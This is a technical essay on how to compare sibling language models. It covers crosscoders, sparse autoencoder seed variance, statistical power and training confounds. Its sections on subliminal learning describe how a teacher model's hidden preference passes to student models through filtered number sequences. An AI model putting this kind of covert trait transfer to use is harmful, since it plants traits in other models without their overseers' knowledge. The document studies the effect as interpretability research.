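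If the stitched model predicts as well as B, then A's early layers contain the information B's later layers need. The reverse might not hold, since A could contain a lot that B lacks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore requires a good stitch in each direction before calling two layers functionally similar. Stitching can also succeed for the wrong reason, because the map can use directions in A's activations that have no effect on A's own behaviour, as *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out. For example, if A carried information about a text's language without using it, and B relied on that information, the stitch could still work.

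### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

None of these methods produces a list of the features that two models share. Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h from that list:

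fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + c

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector dᵢ, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The constants b and c are also learned. The last term of the loss, the L1 penalty, increases with each active feature, so training favors reconstructions that use only a few features. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features. After training, a researcher reads the texts that activate a feature most and tries to say what they have in common.

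An obvious way to compare siblings is to train an autoencoder on each and look for features that appear in only one. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that this can find differences between a model and itself. They trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small public language model, with the same data in the same order. Only the autoencoders' seeds differed. They then paired up the 32,768 features in each so as to make the paired vectors as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

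Only 42% of the features were shared. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unmatched features were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction of their features than TopK ones, and larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction.

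Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. So a "new feature" reported in one sibling might be present in both, but missed by the other sibling's autoencoder. To rule this out, a team needs to train several autoencoders per model and show that the overlap between siblings is clearly lower than the overlap between autoencoders trained on the same model. Giving every autoencoder the same seed doesn't solve this, because some of the agreement might then come from the shared starting point.

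### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids having to match two dictionaries by training one dictionary on both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the tool at Anthropic and described their results as preliminary. For each piece of text, the crosscoder receives an activation from each model, hᴬ and hᴮ, and computes a single list of feature activations from the two together:

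fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · hᴬ + eᵢᴮ · hᴮ + bᵢ)

Separate decoders then rebuild each model's activation from that shared list:

ĥᴬ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ + cᴬ

ĥᴮ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ + cᴮ

Loss = ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A feature is thus defined by the inputs that activate it, and it can point in a different direction in each model. If it helps to rebuild both models' activations, both of its decoder vectors should be fairly long. If it helps with only one, the penalty should shrink the other vector to nothing. Researchers express this as a relative decoder norm. For a base and a chat model, one version is:

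Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d chat‖ − ‖d base‖) / (the larger of the two)]

A feature with equally long vectors scores 0.5, one with no base vector scores 1, and one with no chat vector scores 0.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms in the two models fell into three obvious clusters. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Almost all the shared features pointed in much the same direction in both models, as expected after fine-tuning. But most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret.

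### Features that only look specific

The clean clusters were partly a product of the L1 penalty. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways a crosscoder can label a feature as chat-only when the base model has it too.

One of these is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If the feature's activation is fixed at 1, the crosscoder chooses the length d of each decoder vector to minimise (strength − d)² + λd. The best length is the strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 1, the chat vector gets length 1.5 and the base vector gets length 0. The relative norm is then 1, as it would be if the base model lacked the concept.

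The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Say a shared feature has activation 3 and two decoder vectors of length 1. Its penalty, leaving out λ, is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active at the same time. The reconstruction would be identical and the penalty would be 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6, so the loss is the same for the correct description and the incorrect one. If the concept also appears on some inputs in only one of the models, a fully accurate description takes three features, one shared and two specific, so using only the two specific features saves space in the dictionary. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs of chat-only and base-only features, pointing in nearly the same direction, in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Google's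 Gemma 2 2B.

Their test for both problems, latent scaling, measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations. For each model, they find the multiplier β that makes β × fᵢ × dᵢ (chat) fit the activations best, then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They can also identify which problem occurred from where the missing concept appears in the base activation. It appears in the part the crosscoder failed to rebuild if the cause was complete shrinkage, and in the part that other features rebuilt if the cause was latent decoupling.

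Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Long decoder vectors no longer add to the loss, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. Splitting a shared feature in two now uses two of the n × k activations when one would be enough. The table shows how many features each type of crosscoder labelled as specific to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those labels were false according to latent scaling.

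| Fine-tuned model (compared with the model it came from) | L1: labelled specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled specific | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none labelled |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none labelled |

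BatchTopK is clearly better, but in the last two rows it produced no false labels only because it labelled nothing. It may also miss real features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over a specific one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, so the selection favours shared features.

A causal test on Gemma supported the new labels. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the chat-model contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They then measured how much closer this brought the output to the real chat model's. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they tested the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms. Near the start of a response, the half with the higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with higher relative norms did no better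 than those with lower ones.

Even a correct label doesn't show that fine-tuning created a feature. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

### Crosscoders for unrelated models

Most crosscoder work has compared a model with its fine-tuned version, whose coordinates already nearly match the original's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied crosscoders to models from different developers, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Because these models split text into different tokens, the researchers first had to pair activations from matching stretches of text.

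They also changed the crosscoder to counter its bias toward shared features. Their version reserves a set of features for each model, 5% in the main experiment, and gives those features no decoder vector for the other model. On artificial data with known answers, it recovered more of the model-specific concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also notes that many of the reserved features correspond to shared concepts.

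In real models, no one knows in advance which features are exclusive to one model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the crosscoder's labels by stitching. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. Then they added the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated direction to the second's, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. They counted the feature as highly exclusive if the effects were very different. This check is independent of the crosscoder, but a poor map could make a shared feature look exclusive.

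One Qwen feature, which controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, passed this check and appeared in all five crosscoders trained with different seeds or numbers of reserved features. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. Most of the features labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

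"Exclusive" here means that Llama has no single direction that does what Qwen's does, though Llama may still contain information about the party's positions. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about the feature's origin, and this comparison couldn't show where it came from, because Llama and Qwen differ in training data, tokenizers and post-training.

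## How much do siblings differ by chance?

Probes, neuron matching and crosscoders will all show some differences between two models that differ only in their random seed. Measuring the usual size of these chance differences requires repeated training runs.

### Why a thousand neurons are not a thousand trials

Suppose the team that counted 30 French neurons in its ReLU model and 12 in the SwiGLU sibling examined 1,000 neurons in each. A standard test that treats every neuron as an independent trial would then give a p-value of about 0.005, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the activation function made no difference.

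That test is wrong because the team chose an activation function once per training run, not once per neuron, so it has only one trial per arm. All the neurons in a model started from the same initialization and saw the same data in the same order. If a batch of French text came at a sensitive point early in training, it could have affected dozens of them together.

If an arm has R runs and the team examines n neurons in each, the uncertainty in the arm's average is roughly:

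Variance of the average = V(run) / R + V(neuron) / (R × n)

V(run) measures how much runs differ from each other, and V(neuron) measures how much neurons differ within a run. Suppose V(run) is 4 and V(neuron) is 1,000. Averaging over 1,000 neurons from one run gives an estimate with a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Examining 100,000 neurons from that run only reduces the variance to 4.01, but examining 1,000 neurons from each of five runs reduces it to 1.

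The choice of test questions can mislead in the same way. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a claim about one model from a claim about the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds to support the second kind of claim. They also devised a test, the multi-bootstrap, which draws a new set of seeds and a new set of test questions at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between arms. After 1,000 draws, the p-value is the fraction in which the difference has the opposite sign.

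The researchers tested this method on gender bias, which they measured as the correlation between a model's handling of pronouns and the real share of women and men in 60 occupations. Across the 25 seeds, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They then compared two ways of reducing it using text with swapped gendered pronouns. Training on this text from the beginning gave an average correlation of 0.192, and adding it at the end gave 0.256. Redrawing only the seeds produced a p-value of 0.005, and redrawing only the occupations produced 0.053. Redrawing both produced 0.132, so the apparent advantage of starting early could easily be chance.

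### What changes with the seed

The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and in some training code it also determines which documents share a training sequence. Runs with the same seed can still produce different models, because large-scale training on graphics chips isn't perfectly repeatable. nanochat's *Leaderboard* (2026), a page of results from an open-source project for training small language models, lists seven runs of the same command. Their scores on a set of benchmarks ranged from 0.251 to 0.268.

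Varying starting weights and data order separately is useful because siblings can often share only one of them. Models of different widths can't have the same starting weights but can read the same data in the same order, while models with different training data can start from the same weights. By varying each source separately, a team can learn which one matters more for its measurement and how much noise it can remove by sharing that source.

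The evidence is mixed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that the two sources had about equal influence on how models handled unfamiliar kinds of input, and that neither affected accuracy on familiar kinds. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order matters somewhat more for how much each type of text contributes to learning.

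Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the two sources in another way. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favour a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers to see whether it picked up the preference. When the teacher and student were Pythia models that shared starting weights but not data order, 47% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student. The figure was 16% when they shared data order but not starting weights. Starting weights can evidently still affect a model after 300 billion tokens of training. In models from the OLMo family, however, sharing starting weights made no difference when the training data differed (the figure was 37% either way).

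The measurement can also vary by chance. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), switching off a random set of attention heads in Pythia 1B, as a control, raised a score from 4% to 36%. Across eight more random sets, the score averaged only 8%. Repeating a measurement like this takes little compute because it doesn't require training another model.

### What fifty training runs showed

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of run-to-run variation in GPT-style models. It adds nine seeds to each of the five smallest Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters), giving ten runs per size with 154 checkpoints each.

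For a given size, the runs reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. Their individual answers matched much less well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For most of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, two models with that κ would give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

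Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal representations for seven properties, including parts of speech, sentence structure and sentiment. The probes' accuracy followed nearly the same path through training for every seed, with most of the rise between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The researchers conclude that representations remain similar across seeds. The probes show that the runs contain similar amounts of information about these properties at similar times. Whether the runs store that information in the same way remains untested, because the only measure of direction compared checkpoints within a run.

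Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers whose training error spiked and whose accuracy dropped suddenly. The researchers also sorted every checkpoint into one of five states, using statistics such as the size and variance of its weights. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early and did not make the usual move to the next, and this deviation appeared long before their benchmark scores fell. The method has limited use as an early warning so far, since it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

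Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to compare the models' full predictions. For every token in a sample of text, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two seeds' probabilities p and q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

The sum runs over every possible next token and is zero if the two models agree exactly. The models began with nearly uniform predictions and changed little until about step 16. They then became much more alike up to step 256, as they all learned how common each token is. After that they moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, when they were starting to use context, and then the larger ones slowly converged again. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Every model's prediction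 error fell throughout, so the seeds were improving in different ways.

The size of chance differences therefore depends on when a team compares the siblings and on what text. Two siblings at step 2,000 will differ a lot whatever their design. The seeds also differed less on common tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens, nouns and verbs. A team that compares siblings on rare words should expect more noise than one that uses ordinary text.

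### Few neurons recur

Individual neurons vary far more than probe accuracy does. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens, found each neuron's best match in each of the other four models, and averaged the four correlations. Because even arbitrary directions correlate somewhat, they subtracted the same average computed after randomly rotating the other models' neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the remainder was above 0.5.

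In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and rose to 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons remain universal at later stages of training, and that switching them off significantly raises prediction error.

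If a team matches neurons between a ReLU model and a sibling with another activation function and finds no match for 98% of them, that is roughly the result it would get from two models that differ only in random seed. Those two models may still have learned the same things, because they can represent the same information along different axes.

Coarser measures vary less between seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare every layer of a model with every other layer, and the pattern of similarities was almost the same across three seeds, with a correlation of about 0.995. This agreement may be partly due to how little the measure can detect, since neighbouring layers tend to be similar in any transformer. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale organisation in four small models, but a group of tokens split off from the rest during training in only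 two of them. A researcher who had only the two seeds with the split might have mistaken it for a normal stage of development.

### When a failed run looks more readable

A bad training run can do more damage than adding noise. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with the smallest GPT-2 design, varying only the starting weights and data order. Three failed to converge properly. To score each model's readability, Oskin used each neuron's weights to predict the eight tokens that activate it most, then measured the percentage of correct predictions.

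| Seed | Perplexity (lower is better) | Readability score (%) | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 34.6 | 103.0 |
| 2 | 19.02 | 35.4 | 102.6 |
| 3 | 19.09 | 33.6 | 106.7 |
| 4 | 19.10 | 35.5 | 105.5 |
| 5 | 19.65 | 38.4 | 98.4 |
| 6 (failed) | 21.62 | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| 7 (failed) | 24.39 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| 8 (failed) | 39.51 | 49.2 | 30.3 |

Perplexity measures prediction error on new text. All three failed models scored as more readable than all five good ones. The last column explains why. It counts roughly how many independent directions a model uses to represent different tokens in its first five layers:

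Effective directions = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. The measure is 10 when ten directions are equally important and about 1 when a single direction dominates. Two of the failed models had collapsed to about one or two directions out of 768 in one layer. With so little variation left, a neuron's behaviour is easy to predict.

A team should therefore check that its models are equally good before it compares how readable they are. Oskin separated the seeds by quality alone, before computing any readability score, which prevents a researcher from dropping runs because their scores are inconvenient. Including even one failed run would have shrunk Oskin's reported gap between activation functions by about a third.

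A cutoff doesn't remove the problem entirely. Among the five good runs, the one with the worst perplexity also has the highest readability score and the fewest directions. Five runs are too few to establish a trend, but it would be sensible to report quality beside every readability figure. Excluding failed runs can also hide an effect of the design. If three in eight runs fail with one activation function and none fail with another, comparing only the successful runs misses that difference, so the results should include the number of failures in each arm.

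### How many runs a comparison needs

*nanochat-d26 ClimbMix base model (973M)*, a model card by Julian Minder (2026), reports scores for two siblings, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on text into which researchers had inserted artificial correlations. On CORE, an average over 22 benchmark tasks, the ordinary model scored 0.2485 and its sibling 0.2471. The difference of 0.0014 is much smaller than the run-to-run spread, which Minder puts at about 0.0165. Minder reasonably concludes that the treatment did not measurably change the model's basic ability.

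How many runs would it take to detect a difference that small? Let s be the standard deviation between runs and d the true effect. With n runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is s × √(2/n). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8 × s × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

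n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

If 0.0165 is a standard deviation, the team would need 16 × (0.0165 / 0.0014)², or about 2,200, runs per arm to detect an effect of 0.0014. Detecting an effect as large as the standard deviation would take 16 runs per arm, and detecting an effect half that size would take 64.

But Minder's number is probably the range between the highest and lowest scores, since it matches the 0.01646 range of the seven identical runs on the nanochat page. The standard deviation of those runs is about 0.0052, which lowers the requirement to roughly 220 runs per arm. Seven runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, so the true requirement could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 1,100. The nanochat runs also used a slightly smaller model and repeated one command, so they may miss some of the variation that new seeds would add.

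The same formula works for measurements of a model's internal structure. In the made-up example with three pairs of siblings, the number of French neurons varied by about 5 between runs of the same design, and the estimated effect was 7. Detecting an effect of that size would take about nine runs per arm.

Pairing siblings that share a starting point can reduce the number needed. If the results within each pair have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is about 16 × (1 − ρ) × (s / d)², so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it to a fifth of what it would be with no correlation. Sellam and colleagues used pairing when they gave each of their 25 BERT models extra training on pronoun-swapped text. The bias scores overlapped, ranging from 0.1 to 0.7 before the training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. But most models improved on their own earlier score, and the average drop of 0.162 had a p-value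 of 0.001.

### When there is only one run per arm

Many teams can't afford even nine runs. They can instead repeat only the baseline, often by using a public set of models trained from different seeds and copying its training recipe exactly for the new model, apart from the design change. If the change has no effect, the new model has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all the baseline runs when there are 19 of them. With four baseline runs the chance is 1 in 5, so beating all four isn't strong evidence that the change had an effect.

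Checkpoints from a single run can help estimate how much siblings differ by chance. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. The benchmarks on which these models' scores varied a lot were mostly the same ones on which scores varied a lot between the last checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Checkpoints can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy, and averaging over several of them removes some of the noise. But the checkpoints all share one set of starting weights and one data order, so averaging can't remove the effects of either. The study also measured benchmark scores, and its results may not hold for neuron counts or crosscoder features.

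A team can also use smaller models to estimate the chance variation between siblings. Van der Wal and colleagues found that their probe measures developed in much the same way at every size, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. An estimate from smaller models could still miss a problem that appears only at larger sizes, such as the instability in two of the runs at 410 million parameters.

A study can also concentrate its repeated runs on the setting that matters most to its conclusions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training on artificial sequences first. Its experiments at 3 billion parameters used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so most settings got a single run. The most important setting got three seeds per arm, and each treated model was paired with the untreated model from the same seed.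 The benefit on standard benchmarks held up. Word-for-word text retrieval improved in two seeds but got slightly worse in the third, so the paper bases that claim on the pattern across many settings instead.

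## What else differs between models said to differ in one thing?

Training more seeds averages out chance differences between two arms but doesn't remove a hidden difference, because it affects every run in an arm. Some hidden differences follow from the design choice itself, and others come from tuning, undisclosed training data, contact between the models, or bugs.

### Differences that come with the choice

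Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI, has two versions of each model size (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The pair seems ideal for studying how duplicate text affects a model.

Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The Pile has 334 billion, so the ordinary models never saw about a tenth of it. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion, so those models went through it about one and a half times. In other words, the models meant to avoid repeated text read about 93 billion tokens of it twice. (The second pass has the same documents but not necessarily the same training sequences, as *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out, because the code packs several documents into each sequence.)

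A team can avoid the second pass by using checkpoints from step 98,000, just before it begins. By then both models have been trained on about 206 billion tokens. But the model trained on deduplicated data has covered nearly all of its corpus and the other about 60%, so the amount of distinct text still isn't matched in any simple way. Removing duplicates may also change the mix of sources, since some are repeated in the Pile by design.

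Whether the second pass is a problem depends on the question. For a developer deciding whether to deduplicate on a fixed budget, it is part of the effect, because their own model would also go through the smaller corpus more often. But it confounds the comparison for a researcher asking whether repeated text produces more induction heads, because both models see repeated text. The same is true of the extra normalisation step that came with SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, and of comparisons between models with different tokenizers, where the same number of tokens covers different amounts of text.

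Studies of other questions can also mix the two versions of Pythia. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) examined how weights change during training in Pythia models of different sizes. The two smallest were trained on the original Pile, and the larger ones on the deduplicated version. The study rightly checked larger models trained on the original Pile too, and found similar behaviour.

### Settings tuned for one arm

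Giving both models identical settings can also be unfair. The best learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, often depends on the model's design. Biderman and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for their Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 0.00012 for the one with 12 billion. Comparing Pythia models of different sizes therefore also means comparing different learning rates, but using a single rate for every size would probably have disadvantaged some of them.

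Tang and colleagues found a case where a poorly chosen learning rate could hide an effect completely. Earlier work had suggested that subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's animal preference from number sequences, requires an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They trained students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and tried a range of learning rates with both AdamW and plain gradient descent. The preference transferred at least as strongly with plain gradient descent as with AdamW, but the best learning rate for plain gradient descent was several hundred times larger.

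In a fair comparison, researchers search equally hard for good settings in each arm and don't choose those settings using the same measurement they report. Tang and colleagues chose each rate on one set of prompts and reported results on another. In a study of internals, it would be safer still to choose the rate by prediction error before looking inside the models.

### Models of unequal ability

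Suppose design B learns faster than design A, and a team wants to know which produces more induction heads. The numbers in this example are made up, and "loss" means prediction error.

| Training steps | A: loss | A: induction heads | B: loss | B: induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 20,000 | 3.2 | 4 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 30,000 | 3.0 | 6 | 2.9 | 7 |

B has one more head than A at any given step, but one fewer at any given loss. At a loss of 3.0, for example, A has six heads and B has five. If the models are matched on computation, either could have more heads, depending on how much computation each step takes. If a step of B took one and a half times as much computation as a step of A, 20,000 steps of B would take as much as 30,000 steps of A, and A would again have more heads.

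Both conclusions are correct, but they answer different questions. Matching on steps suits someone choosing a design for a training run of fixed length, while matching on loss suits someone asking whether B has more induction heads than its ability alone would lead us to expect. But when the models in the example are matched at a loss of 3.0, A has trained on 50% more text than B and may be at a different point in its learning-rate schedule. Loss is also a result of the design, so matching on it removes any part of the effect that comes from B's better predictions. A team with checkpoints can avoid choosing a single match by plotting the number of heads against both steps and loss.

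Models matched on accuracy can also differ in how much they gain from further training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%.

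### What a base model has already seen

Researchers often compare a base model with its chat version to see what post-training did. This works best if the base model was trained only on ordinary text, but many base models were also trained on instructions paired with answers. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) says that Alibaba's Qwen team mixed instruction data into pretraining. The Allen Institute added it during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the midtraining data for OLMo 2 included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that about 6% of the successor model's midtraining text was instruction data and over 8% was artificial examples of step-by-step thinking, both included to prepare the model for post-training.

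*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that nobody can rule out that Llama and Mistral base models were trained on other models' output. So if a crosscoder finds a feature for answering questions in both one of these base models and its chat version, that isn't good evidence that ordinary text produces such a feature.

Pretraining data can also change the effect of later training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several models on maths problems, and in one version of the experiment they assigned rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards.

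Shao and colleagues found that before training, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28.0% of the others. After training, even with rewards unrelated to correctness, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers. Random rewards had apparently strengthened a useful habit from pretraining.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards do this. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of a response and may favour responses the model already tends to give. Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.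 *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model towards retrieving stored answers. But Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated problems, so memorised answers can't fully explain the effect.

Mao and colleagues also showed that a little extra pretraining can change the outcome. They took OLMo 2 at the end of its main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and again 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They trained both checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. The midtraining data contained both maths and instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

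Sibling studies should include another comparison model. A team that compares Qwen's internals before and after reinforcement learning might attribute the changes to the rewards for correct answers. A sibling trained on random rewards would show how many of those changes happen even when rewards don't depend on correctness. It would also be sensible to repeat the comparison on another model family.

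### Small models taught by large ones

Models of different sizes in one family often differ in more than size. Google trained its smaller Gemma 2 models by distillation, in which a student learns to match the probabilities of a larger teacher. As given in *Gemma 2* (2024), the student minimises:

Loss = −Σ P(teacher) × log P(student)

The distillation loss sums over possible next tokens. Ordinary pretraining is the special case in which the teacher gives all its probability to the token that actually came next. In distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to other tokens. The model sizes also differ in how much text they were trained on. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports 2 trillion tokens for the 2B model, 8 trillion for the 9B and 13 trillion for the 27B.

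Like Gemma, other model families have siblings that differ in more than size. Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 by pruning, which removes parts of a network, and then trained them on the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, according to the model card on NVIDIA's *Llama 3.2 1B* page. The smallest Qwen2 model trained on 12 trillion tokens chosen by a looser quality standard, while most of its larger siblings trained on 7 trillion higher-quality tokens. OLMo 2's developers finished the 1B model with a single midtraining run, but averaged the weights from several runs for each of the larger models.

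We can still fairly compare Gemma 2 2B with its own chat version, because they share the same pretraining. But we can't assume that a difference between the 2B and 27B models comes from size.

### Siblings that learn from each other

One sibling model can influence another through distillation or by generating text that the other is trained on. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes using Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a chat model from the previous generation, to write some of the pretraining data for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 base models were therefore trained partly on a chat model's output.

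Filtering a model's output might not prevent its traits from passing to models trained on that output. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who discovered subliminal learning, filtered out explicit references to the teacher model's preferred animal, and the student models still acquired the preference. According to their theory, if the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, a small step towards reproducing the teacher's output, on any data, also tends to move the student towards the teacher in other ways. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

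Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. When the student and teacher came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. Among those students, the animal's probability typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. Among students in other pairs that also exceeded every control, the typical rise was 6.0 points if the pair shared starting weights but not data order, and 0.8 points if it shared neither. When students instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as in distillation, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

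*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is fragile, because it depends on the size of LoRA's added matrices and disappears when all the weights are trained. Tang and colleagues also saw no effect when they trained all the weights with AdamW, at any of eight learning rates. But when they used plain gradient descent, the preference passed to the student. So the effect can occur without LoRA, but it depends heavily on the training settings.

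Contact between sibling models will usually make them more alike. A study could then underestimate the effect of a design choice, or mistake the resulting similarity for evidence that models develop the same internals independently. It is hard to say how serious this problem is for internals, because the experiments measured preferences in the models' output, mostly for animals, rather than features or circuits.

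### Bugs and reruns

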